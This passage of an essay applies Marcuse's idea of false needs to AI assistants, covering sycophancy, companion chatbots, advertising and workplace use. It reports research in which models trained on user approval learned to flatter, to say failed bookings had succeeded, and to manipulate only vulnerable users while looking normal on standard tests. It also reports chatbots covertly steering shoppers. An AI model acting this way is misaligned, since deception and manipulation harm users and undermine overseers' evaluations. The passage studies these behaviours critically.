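Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The system may follow a policy only if that policy does at least as well as inaction by every taste the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must not pick one if another would do better by some taste and no worse by any. Suppose that without the assistant, Ruth would have ten conversations with her brother-in-law and rate them as she rates any challenging advice. Ten agreeable sessions with the assistant would fail, because by her first taste they are worth 50 points and the conversations with him are worth 60.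 Ten challenging sessions would pass, but she would be no better off than if she had talked to him. If she instead had nobody to call, and having no advice were worth nothing to her by any taste, both kinds of session would pass. Each would be best by one of her tastes, so the rule wouldn't choose between them. The test therefore becomes easier to pass after an assistant has removed someone's alternatives, if the company measures inaction from that point on.

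Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits influence that people may reasonably object to or is so cautious that the system could often do nothing. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which past or future self they should help.

### Whether a longer view would help

After the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help with anything that pleases people at first and disappoints them later. In Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait, a misleading headline gets a click today, but readers come to trust the site less, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead never accounts for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

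Planning further ahead can also increase the reward a system gets from influencing its users. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100, so the total is positive by the third. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the average long-run reward after the switch is higher than any the system could get without it, a system that maximises total reward will make the switch, provided its horizon is long enough for the continuing gains to outweigh the one-time loss.

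Ruth's ten sessions follow Bob's pattern rather than the clickbait one, because agreeing with her becomes worthwhile only when the system looks at least eight sessions ahead. So whether OpenAI's remedy works depends on how people respond to months of agreeable advice. If they tire of it, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction will discourage flattery. If they come to like it, the same remedy could encourage flattery, and the company's long-term figures would look excellent. OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. That gives Ruth more control, but her tastes would change between January and April, and so would her choice.

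### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the training loop on a small scale. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. It held conversations with users simulated by language models, and each conversation could earn a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make approved answers more likely, and repeated the process several times. They note that companies have good reasons to use this kind of feedback, because users give it for free and it suits the commercial aim of keeping them satisfied.

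The researchers tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users said they badly wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, the model learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree even with extreme opinions. When a booking system failed, it learned to tell users their booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. When users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

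Most of this is not induced preference change. The simulated drug users and partisans already wanted encouragement and agreement, and the model provided them. The travellers wanted a ticket throughout, and the model won their approval by misleading them about whether they had one. Only the undecided users come close to Ruth's case, because the model could earn higher ratings later by first persuading them to act. This was possible only because the researchers had specified that users who took the harmful step would enjoy it and might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. It tests what training would do if people responded this way, not whether they do.

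The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no more of either than before the training. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this problem.

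All the users were simulated, and the cues that marked the vulnerable ones may have been easier to detect than those real people give. The experiment still shows how readily training can find whatever earns approval, but only experiments on people can show whether an assistant changes what they approve of.

### Experiments on people's opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. The participants then answered a survey about their own opinions.

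People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote noticeably different posts from those who wrote unaided. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the critical assistant by 0.19. These effects are small, but each participant used the assistant only once.

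Only 30% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and only 10% noticed when it argued for their view. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before they started, and even these answers differed slightly between the groups, apparently because of the assistant. To find out whether Ruth's taste has changed, someone would therefore need to have asked her about it in January, because her memory of what she used to like may have changed too.

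The assistant affected participants' first sentences about as much as their last, which suggests that good arguments weren't gradually persuading them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing a view down may itself make people more inclined to hold it, especially if they had no firm opinion before. This effect would matter less for Ruth, who mostly reads what her assistant writes.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the work to other questions in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on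 social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. These results make it less likely that the earlier finding was specific to social media, a subject on which many people have no settled view.

How long such shifts last is less clear. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session and left that question to later research, though they thought the change was probably temporary. The later experiments also measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that an election could be decided by 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Even a small shift could therefore matter, but only if it lasted until polling day. The researchers also deliberately made the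 assistants in these experiments one-sided. Ordinary assistants are usually less one-sided, but people use them far more often.

### From opinions to tastes

People can change their opinions without changing their tastes. Someone can come to believe that social media is good for society, for example, and still like the same writing, friends and advice as before. To create the circle that Horkheimer and Adorno described, an assistant would have to affect the standard people use to rate it, and neither of these studies tested that.

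The experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes a little closer. People looked at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could revise their own. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with it also made their own judgements more biased. Ruth's idea of harsh advice could perhaps shift in a similar way. The researchers could tell that people had become less accurate because each set contained more sad faces or more happy ones, but nobody can check in the same way whether a reply about a lease is too harsh.

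In the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the assistant. Their tastes may have changed, but they may also have learned what the assistant was good for or got better at asking it questions. The researchers could have begun to distinguish these explanations by also showing everyone the same dozen pieces of advice on the first and last days, including some blunt advice from a relative.

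## Whether the needs that assistants serve meet Marcuse's conditions

Even if a researcher made that comparison and found that the assistant had changed Ruth's taste in advice, her new taste would count as a false need only if it met Marcuse's conditions of origin and function. Whether her pleasure in it deserved protection would depend on his blocking condition.

Whether a need meets these conditions may depend on what people use an assistant for. Ruth has now fallen out with her brother-in-law, who told the whole family at Easter that the garden centre would ruin her. She left before pudding and asked the assistant that night whether she was right to go. Martin, a widowed lorry driver, talks to a companion chatbot in his cab most evenings. Anita handles claims for an insurance firm and uses an assistant to summarise files and draft letters. Martin and Anita are invented, like Ruth, but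 researchers have studied real people who use assistants in each of these ways.

### How assistants earn money

To judge whose interest a need serves, a critic should start with how the companies make money. OpenAI sells subscriptions to individuals, services to businesses and metered access to developers, and in February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented the plan as a way to give more people access to AI. With the same announcement, OpenAI brought Go, a cheaper subscription, to the United States at $8 a month.

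The first advertisements went to logged-in American adults who used the free version or Go. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), they ran in more than 40 countries and tens of thousands of advertisers used the system. Advertising revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion, which is a projection of recent income over a whole year. People on the more expensive plans see no advertisements, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

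The advertisement appears below the answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes how the system chooses it. Advertisers set a maximum bid, and the suggested starting bid for those who pay per click is $3 to $5. The system then runs an auction based on both bid and relevance, and the runner-up's bid helps set the price. Relevance depends partly on the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. If Ruth asks how to keep seedlings warm in March, a company that sells greenhouse heaters may pay OpenAI several dollars when she clicks.

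OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see conversations. It also says that it won't place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. If OpenAI keeps these promises, a heater company can't buy a more favorable answer about its heaters, but OpenAI still gains when Ruth brings ChatGPT more of her shopping decisions. In August, OpenAI said that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. It did not define the phrase, but in advertising "native" usually means that an advertisement resembles the material around it. Such advertisements would be hard to keep clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

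Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google places advertisements above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages, and in some markets inside them. Anthropic says that its assistant, Claude, will carry no advertisements and no product placements that users haven't asked for.

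### Whether people notice sponsored answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can steer shoppers. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models. In one chatbot group, it showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In another, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose them.

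Participants who used the search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, about what chance would produce. The rate was 26.8% with neutral placement in the chat, which was not significantly higher. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot used persuasion. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, it was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the rate was 40.7%.

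Fewer than a quarter of people said they had noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and only about 15% did when it concealed the persuasion. People who chatted were more satisfied than people who searched, but no more confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar instead of the book. After they revealed which books had been sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, though most of those who had wanted the book still did.

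The large effect came from letting sponsors influence the answer, which OpenAI says it doesn't do, so the experiment is better evidence about what more "native" formats could do than about ChatGPT's current advertisements. The participants had come for a book, so the chatbot influenced which book they took without creating their need for one. Similarly, the heater company is competing for a purchase that Ruth's seedlings may require anyway.

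An older study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), tested a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, depending on the version they used, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those asked about a "sponsored" icon had not noticed it. These findings make it hard to interpret OpenAI's report that its pilot had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the advertisements. The advertisements may be harmless, or people may not be looking at them closely.

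People who suspect an assistant is steering them can reduce it by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations to about one forty-seventh of their previous rate across ten open models, and to zero for two of OpenAI's. But shoppers who don't notice the steering have no reason to ask for a table.

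### When a profit motive becomes an interest in repression

A company can profit from a need without having an interest in anyone's repression, as the soap manufacturer did. One test for such an interest is whether the company would lose income if the problem that brought someone to its product went away.

OpenAI would lose very little if Ruth made up with her brother-in-law, because she would still have heaters and leases to ask about. It might lose more if he became her adviser again, so it has a mild interest in her not going back to him, though it had no part in the quarrel. The case is stronger for Martin, because the companion company might well lose a customer if he found friends to spend his evenings with. Dating agencies have the same problem and survive partly because satisfied couples recommend them, but a business that sells company to lonely people still has a direct interest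 in their staying lonely.

Anita's employer, an insurance firm, pays for her assistant. The AI company may earn much the same whether she goes home at five or at eight, but the insurance firm gains if she gets through more files for the same salary. The firm therefore has an interest in her toil, and it had that interest long before the software existed.

Advertising is the closest match to Marcuse's text, since his list of false needs includes the need to consume as advertisements suggest. OpenAI says that in most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. If the advertisements work, people buy more, and some will work longer to pay for it. But the same is true of other advertising, such as posters at bus stops, so this is an objection to advertising rather than to assistants.

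When users pay a flat subscription, the company profits most from those who renew each month and seldom ask anything, because every answer costs money to compute. It then has no reason to lengthen Martin's evenings with the assistant, though it has a reason to make cancelling feel like a loss. A non-profit has no shareholders, but if its funders judge it by how many people use its assistant, its staff will also want people to keep coming back. With an open model, which anyone can download and run on a suitable computer, nobody needs to earn anything from a conversation, but the model may still flatter people if its makers trained it on users' approval.

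This is a problem for the origin condition. Suppose Martin's neighbour runs the same model at home for free and comes to depend on it just as much. Marcuse's definition might then make Martin's need false and his neighbour's merely unfortunate, although both men spend their evenings the same way. Knowing where a need came from helps a critic decide whom to hold responsible for it, but the two men could reasonably care more about how it affects them.

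### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Martin was lonely before he had a chatbot, so the chatbot's maker didn't create his need for companionship, but it may have created or enlarged his need for a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warm assistant can do this. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that made it behave as though it wanted a relationship, with jokes, shared confidences and signs of affection. They then added or subtracted measured amounts of this pattern to make five versions, ranging from very warm to very cold.

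The researchers then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers measured liking, meaning how engaging and likeable people found the assistant, separately from wanting, meaning the desire to continue, which they measured mainly by how sad people felt when the conversations ended.

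In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. But over the month, sadness at parting was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew faster. People who had used the warm versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for how inclined they had been at the start. A single conversation had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

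Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that an assistant can increase demand for AI companionship. It supports one part of the circle Horkheimer and Adorno described better than any evidence they had. The effects are small, however, and people who report an intention in a survey may not form the habit. The researchers also tested whether participants would give up time for the assistant. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Those who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had talked to it once, though the researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random.

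Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, and both rose in 45%. That 23% includes people who used cold versions, so warmth can't explain all of it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one more would want it more while liking it less. When people also talked about their feelings rather than politics, the estimate was one in 11.

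Marcuse expected that satisfying a false need would usually be gratifying, but these people's desire grew as their enjoyment declined. Their case is closer to that of the drinker with his plum brandy. This pattern is also a reason to distrust ratings from a first conversation, when the warm versions had their greatest advantage.

Kirk and colleagues chose how warm the assistant was, so the experiment doesn't show that companies set out to create this demand. But they also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far below the warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial. The researchers suggest that training on short-term approval may be responsible.

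### Whether an office assistant prolongs toil

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse writes that mechanisation might release people's energy into "a yet uncharted realm of freedom beyond necessity", where they would no longer have to prove themselves on the market to earn a living. He calls the machine's power only the "stored-up and projected power of man" and says that it could become the basis of this new freedom. He thought advanced industrial societies could already achieve this, but that they used their machinery in a way that imposed its demands on free time as well as working time. On this view, an assistant that does half of someone's paperwork could give them free afternoons or twice as many files, depending on who controls the time it saves.

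Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied what happened to that time at a 200-person American technology company. Ye described the study in a 2026 interview with Laura Counts of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley. For eight months she regularly watched people at work, sat in on their meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees worked faster, worked across more of the day, and took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to the software at lunch or in the evening when they had an idea. Some kept several AI processes running while they did something else.

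Often nobody had asked them to do this. But Ye describes how it could become hard to stop, because when people produce more, others come to expect more, and the extra effort becomes standard. If this happens at Anita's firm, the first colleague who clears files after supper does so by choice, but the tenth may feel she has to. Her need for the assistant then resembles the nurse's need for a car, which was real only because of how others had arranged the town.

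The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the extra work was due to AI. The research was still in progress, and people at a small technology company may be unusually keen on new tools. But a much larger Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant change in pay or hours. Workers said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before most workers could leave several AI agents running in the background. Official records also wouldn't count a prompt typed during lunch. Both studies could therefore be right, if people did more work in the same recorded hours.

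Even if Anita's days are busier, her need for the assistant doesn't necessarily perpetuate toil. As with the warehouse worker's holiday, a critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the assistant, she might have had fewer files, or the same number and later nights. Marcuse's condition would fit if she and her colleagues had been about to demand more staff, but dropped the demand because the assistant made their workload just bearable enough. Neither study looked for this kind of effect.

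### Loneliness and quarrels

A companion chatbot could perpetuate misery by keeping people lonely. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after participants' month of conversations. The estimated difference in effect between the warm and cold versions was zero for emotional health and close to zero for social health. People who discussed their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The researchers think this may be because pleasant but unhelpful conversations took time from activities that would have helped.

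*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, and to spend less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so their loneliness could have caused the heavy use. A man like Martin would appear in such data as a lonely heavy user even if the chatbot were the best part of his day.

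The evidence on quarrels is more direct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 Americans, and the version published in *Science* (2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some people's actions as justified and other people's as unjustified. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

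People whose model took their side were less willing to make amends, by about half a point, or 10%. In the other two experiments, people imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a single AI reply. Agreeable replies reduced this willingness by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

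If Ruth reacts as these participants did, she will be somewhat slower to ring her brother-in-law, and the quarrel may last longer. Prolonged quarrels are a fair example of the aggressiveness and misery in Marcuse's definition, though on a domestic scale. But the researchers didn't check whether participants later apologised. Some perhaps shouldn't have, since a person who stops apologising to a bully doesn't make anything worse, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts.

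### Whether agreeable advice keeps people from seeing what is wrong

In all three experiments, agreement also made people more certain that they were right. Those who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right, a 25% difference. For imagined disputes, the differences were 62% and 43%. One possible reason is that the agreeable replies referred less often to the other person and their point of view. The assistant might discuss Ruth's humiliation at length without asking why a man who keeps the books for several shops was so alarmed.

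People nevertheless preferred the agreeable model. They rated its answers between 9% and 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and, in the experiment with real conflicts, said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They often described it as fair, honest or objective. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI model rather than a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Ruth could therefore be rating the advice highly because it agrees with her, even though that agreement makes it harder for her to see her own part in the quarrel.

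The main weakness of these experiments is the comparison. According to the 2025 version, the researchers instructed the less agreeable model to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and harsh criticism, and the criticism may account for much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

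They also tested how common such agreement is in eleven widely used models, which endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In forum disputes where readers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. Seven of the eleven were open-weight models, so agreeableness isn't confined to assistants that only their makers can run. People have always liked others to take their side. The experiments show that an agreeable assistant satisfies this desire, which helps explain why a company would profit from one, but they don't show that any company created the desire.

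Marcuse was more concerned with what people fail to see in their society, and being wrong about a family quarrel is a much smaller failure. Someone may think too well of her own conduct in a quarrel and still see clearly what is wrong with commercial leases. Researchers could test the larger claim by measuring whether people who get agreeable advice about debt or overwork become less likely to blame their landlord, their employer or the law. The experiments on quarrels didn't measure anything like this.

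Kirk and colleagues found that people with a warm assistant came to see it more as a friend and less as a tool, although most still thought of it mainly as a tool. In Martin's case too, the trial doesn't show whether thinking of the chatbot as a friend would stop him asking why his job leaves him in a lay-by five nights a week, or make that easier for him to talk about.

Anita may be in the best position to notice. Ye found that people spoke of momentum and new abilities when describing how they felt from moment to moment, but described themselves as busier and less able to switch off when they looked back. Their pleasure in the tool did not stop them from recognising the strain once an interviewer asked them to step back. This counts against the blocking condition, though people don't usually have an interviewer at work to prompt this. Ye recommends that firms build in pauses for reflection,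 including one before a major decision so that someone can argue against it.

Some conversations with AI also make people more critical. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it using evidence. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to disagree, just as Cheng and colleagues had instructed theirs to agree. Whether an assistant weakens or improves people's judgement depends a lot on those instructions, and in ordinary use the company writes many of them.

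### Needs that Marcuse would call true

Suppose a tenant receives a letter telling him to leave within a week, and he asks an assistant how much notice the law requires and how to reply. Lodging is one of Marcuse's vital needs, and the tenant's need for an answer serves it directly. A mother who asks which foods are safe for a child with a severe nut allergy is trying to feed him, which is also a vital need. Marcuse doesn't mention health separately, but he measures vital needs by what a society can provide, and a society with good medical knowledge can do a lot to protect health.

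These remain true needs even if a company profits from them, as a baker profits from hunger. They also remain true needs if the assistant answers badly, but then they go unmet, and the tenant may be worse off than if he had gone to an advice centre. A pleasing manner is a greater risk here than in a conversation about novels, because he may accept a wrong answer that sounds kind.

The example also shows why one verdict can't cover assistants as a whole. Marcuse classified needs as true or false, and the same product can serve both kinds for the same person. The tenant might get accurate advice about his notice period and, later that evening, ask to hear again that his ex-wife was entirely to blame.

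On the present evidence, none of the three uses clearly meets all of Marcuse's conditions, and each falls short in a different place.

| Use | Origin: did someone with an interest in repression impose the need? | Function: does the need perpetuate toil or misery? | Blocking: does satisfying it keep people from seeing and changing what is wrong? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable advice about a quarrel | Not shown. Companies gain when people return, but the liking for agreement is older than assistants. | Plausible. People became less willing to make repairs. | Partly shown for people's own faults, but untested for faults in society. | A comparison with a neutral adviser, and a record of what happened to the quarrels |
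| A companion chatbot | Partly shown. Warm assistants increased the wish for AI companionship, and sellers can gain from continued loneliness, but the researchers set the warmth. | Not shown. A month of warmth brought no clear benefit and no clear harm. | Unknown. | Longer trials that check whether chatbots replace friends, and whether users stop asking why they are lonely |
| An assistant for office work | Partly plausible. Employers gain from extra work, though employees often began it unasked. | Mixed. One firm saw work intensify, while Danish records showed no change in hours. | Doubtful. Employees recognised the strain when they looked back. | Comparable workplaces without AI, and a record of who gets the time saved |

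## The objection that calling a need false is arbitrary

Suppose researchers collected all the missing evidence and found that Ruth's taste for agreeable advice met every one of Marcuse's conditions. She could still ask what business it was of his. She is an adult, she likes her evenings with the assistant, and Marcuse chose the conditions. Her complaint becomes a serious argument when someone sets out its premises:

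1. Anyone who calls a felt need false judges it by a standard other than the person's present endorsement of it.
2. That standard is either what the person would endorse if she were free, or what the critic endorses.
3. Nobody can know what unfree people would endorse if they were free.
4. The critic's endorsement has no special authority.

If all four claims are true, a critic who separates true needs from false ones is only reporting his own preferences, and the distinction is arbitrary.

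### MacIntyre, Heller, Leiss and Berlin

In a hostile 1970 book about Marcuse, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asks how Marcuse has "acquired the right to say of others what their true needs are", and then "How has he escaped the indoctrination which affects others?" (both quoted in Fitzgerald, *Human Needs and Politics*, 1985). The first question is about Marcuse's standing to judge other people's needs, which he could lack even if he judged them correctly. The second is about evidence, and it's harder for him to answer. If indoctrination is complete, it reached him too, and his list of false needs may be one of its products. If it is incomplete, other people may have escaped as well, and he ought to ask them before he speaks for them.

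Agnes Heller, a Hungarian philosopher, came to the objection from within Marxism. According to Feldman's *Needs*, she argued in a 1976 book on Marx that society shapes even the needs we call natural, though she still thought people should reject manipulated ones. In her essay "Can 'True' and 'False' Needs Be Posited?" (1980), she rejected the division into true and false because theorists who sort a whole society's needs must assume that they stand outside it and know the truth about it, which she thought nobody could do. She therefore accepted all felt needs as real, but left open whether people ought to satisfy them. Heller had lived under a government that claimed to know what its citizens required. *Agnes Heller*, an article on her work, connects the 1976 book to her later description of Soviet-type societies as a "dictatorship over needs" (1983).

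William Leiss, whom Fitzgerald calls Marcuse's pupil, doubted that anyone could sort true needs from false ones. In *The Limits to Satisfaction* (1976), he argued that every human need has a material side and a symbolic side. A clerk's winter coat keeps him warm and also keeps up his position at the office, and nobody can isolate the warmth as the true need. Leiss thought that people surrounded by thousands of changing products struggled instead to work out which goods would satisfy which needs. Ruth might recognise this problem, since in one evening she gets advice about a lease, some praise and some company, and she would struggle to say which of them she came for. In a study of advertising, Kline and Leiss reject both the radical account in which false consciousness gives rise to false needs and the cheerful view that people are better off whenever they consume more.

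In "Two Concepts of Liberty", a 1958 Oxford lecture that predates *One-Dimensional Man*, Isaiah Berlin warned that the wish to be one's own master can end up justifying rule by others. People divide themselves into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that desires. Someone then identifies the higher self with what a party or state wants for them. This lets officials ignore what people say and claim to be carrying out what they "really" want. Berlin accepted that people can be blind to their own good and that coercing them for its sake is sometimes justifiable. He objected to the further claim that their real selves have agreed to it, so it isn't coercion. He called this a "monstrous impersonation".

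### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

A critic would not have to guess what free people would endorse if a want's origin were enough to discredit it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued this way in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He thought that in rich countries production itself creates many of the wants that economists usually cite to justify it, partly through advertising and partly because people see what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. In his view, meeting a want can't be urgent if someone had to contrive it first, and he concluded that affluent societies needed more public services rather than more goods.

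The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 article that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He accepts as "perfectly true" the first part of the argument, that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to desire everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he denies that learned wants are therefore less important. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children such tastes, and even employ writers to do so. If wants created by their suppliers had no value, literature would be worthless, and so would nearly everything else that people have achieved beyond survival.

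Marcuse doesn't call a need false merely because it has a social origin. Hayek's argument fully answers anyone who does, but Marcuse's definition combines a particular kind of origin with a harmful function, and Hayek's examples don't address that combination. A moneylender might pay for magnificent weddings in a poor village until no family dares to hold a plain one, then lend the next families the cost at a rate that takes them ten years to repay. The villagers learned to want such weddings, as Hayek learned to want Trollope, but the lender gains from keeping them in debt, and they work longer because of it. Someone can object to this arrangement without objecting to learned tastes in general.

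Hayek's second defence bears more directly on assistants. He admits that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denies that any producer can, because rival producers are trying to do the same and many other influences act on the consumer. Even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, he thinks, the example of other consumers would soon offset that pressure.

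Competition restrains a producer's influence over what customers want only if its rivals encourage different wants. Two car makers compete over which car a man buys, but both want him to drive. Ruth can switch to another company's assistant in a minute, but if that company also trains on users' approval, she may get much the same encouragement. Other people's example can influence her only if she sees it. She can't watch her neighbours take advice the way she could see their new car, and she no longer contacts the one relative whose advice used to differ from the assistant's.

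Hayek's word "determine" also sets a very demanding standard. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, nearly four in ten people resisted even the openly persuasive chatbot, so it determined nobody's choice in Hayek's sense, but its influence was still large enough to be valuable to a publisher. To show imposition, a critic has to show only that the influence was large and deliberate. In that experiment it was both, but harm was missing, because most people ended up with a book they were happy to read.

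### Standards that belong to neither the user nor the critic

Since a need's origin alone can't discredit it, a critic has to judge it by some standard. The objector assumes that this standard must override what the person endorses now, but people often endorse things with reservations, and the critic can appeal to those. If a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't, his wife can call it a bad need by his own present standard. Ruth has a similar conflict but doesn't notice it. She approves of the assistant and also wants to avoid bankruptcy, so if its encouragement leads her to sign a bad lease, something she approves of has worked against something she wants.

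These cases don't help with a contented consumer whose wishes are all consistent. The objector offers two possible standards for judging his needs: what he would endorse if he were free, or what the critic endorses. Marcuse also considers the harm to other people. He says that people must undo repressive needs for the sake of the happy individual and also of "all those whose misery is the price of his satisfaction". A man may love cheap shirts and have no regrets, but the women who sew them for fourteen hours a day can object to his need because they suffer for it, without any theory of what he would want if he were free.

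An objector can reply that anyone who counts the seamstresses' misery is still endorsing a standard. That's true, but if "what the critic endorses" covers every reason anyone might give, then saying that the critic's endorsement has no special authority amounts to saying that no reason is better than any other. MacIntyre and Berlin didn't believe that, since they gave reasons against coercion and expected readers to find them good.

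But the seamstresses' complaint shows only that the man's need is harmful, not that he is mistaken about his own good. Marcuse wanted to claim both, and for the second claim he does need to know what the man would think in better circumstances.

### What free people would want

Marcuse concedes a good deal to this objection. He doesn't accept unfree people's answers about which of their needs are false as their own, and he offers no way to work out in advance what they would answer if they were free.

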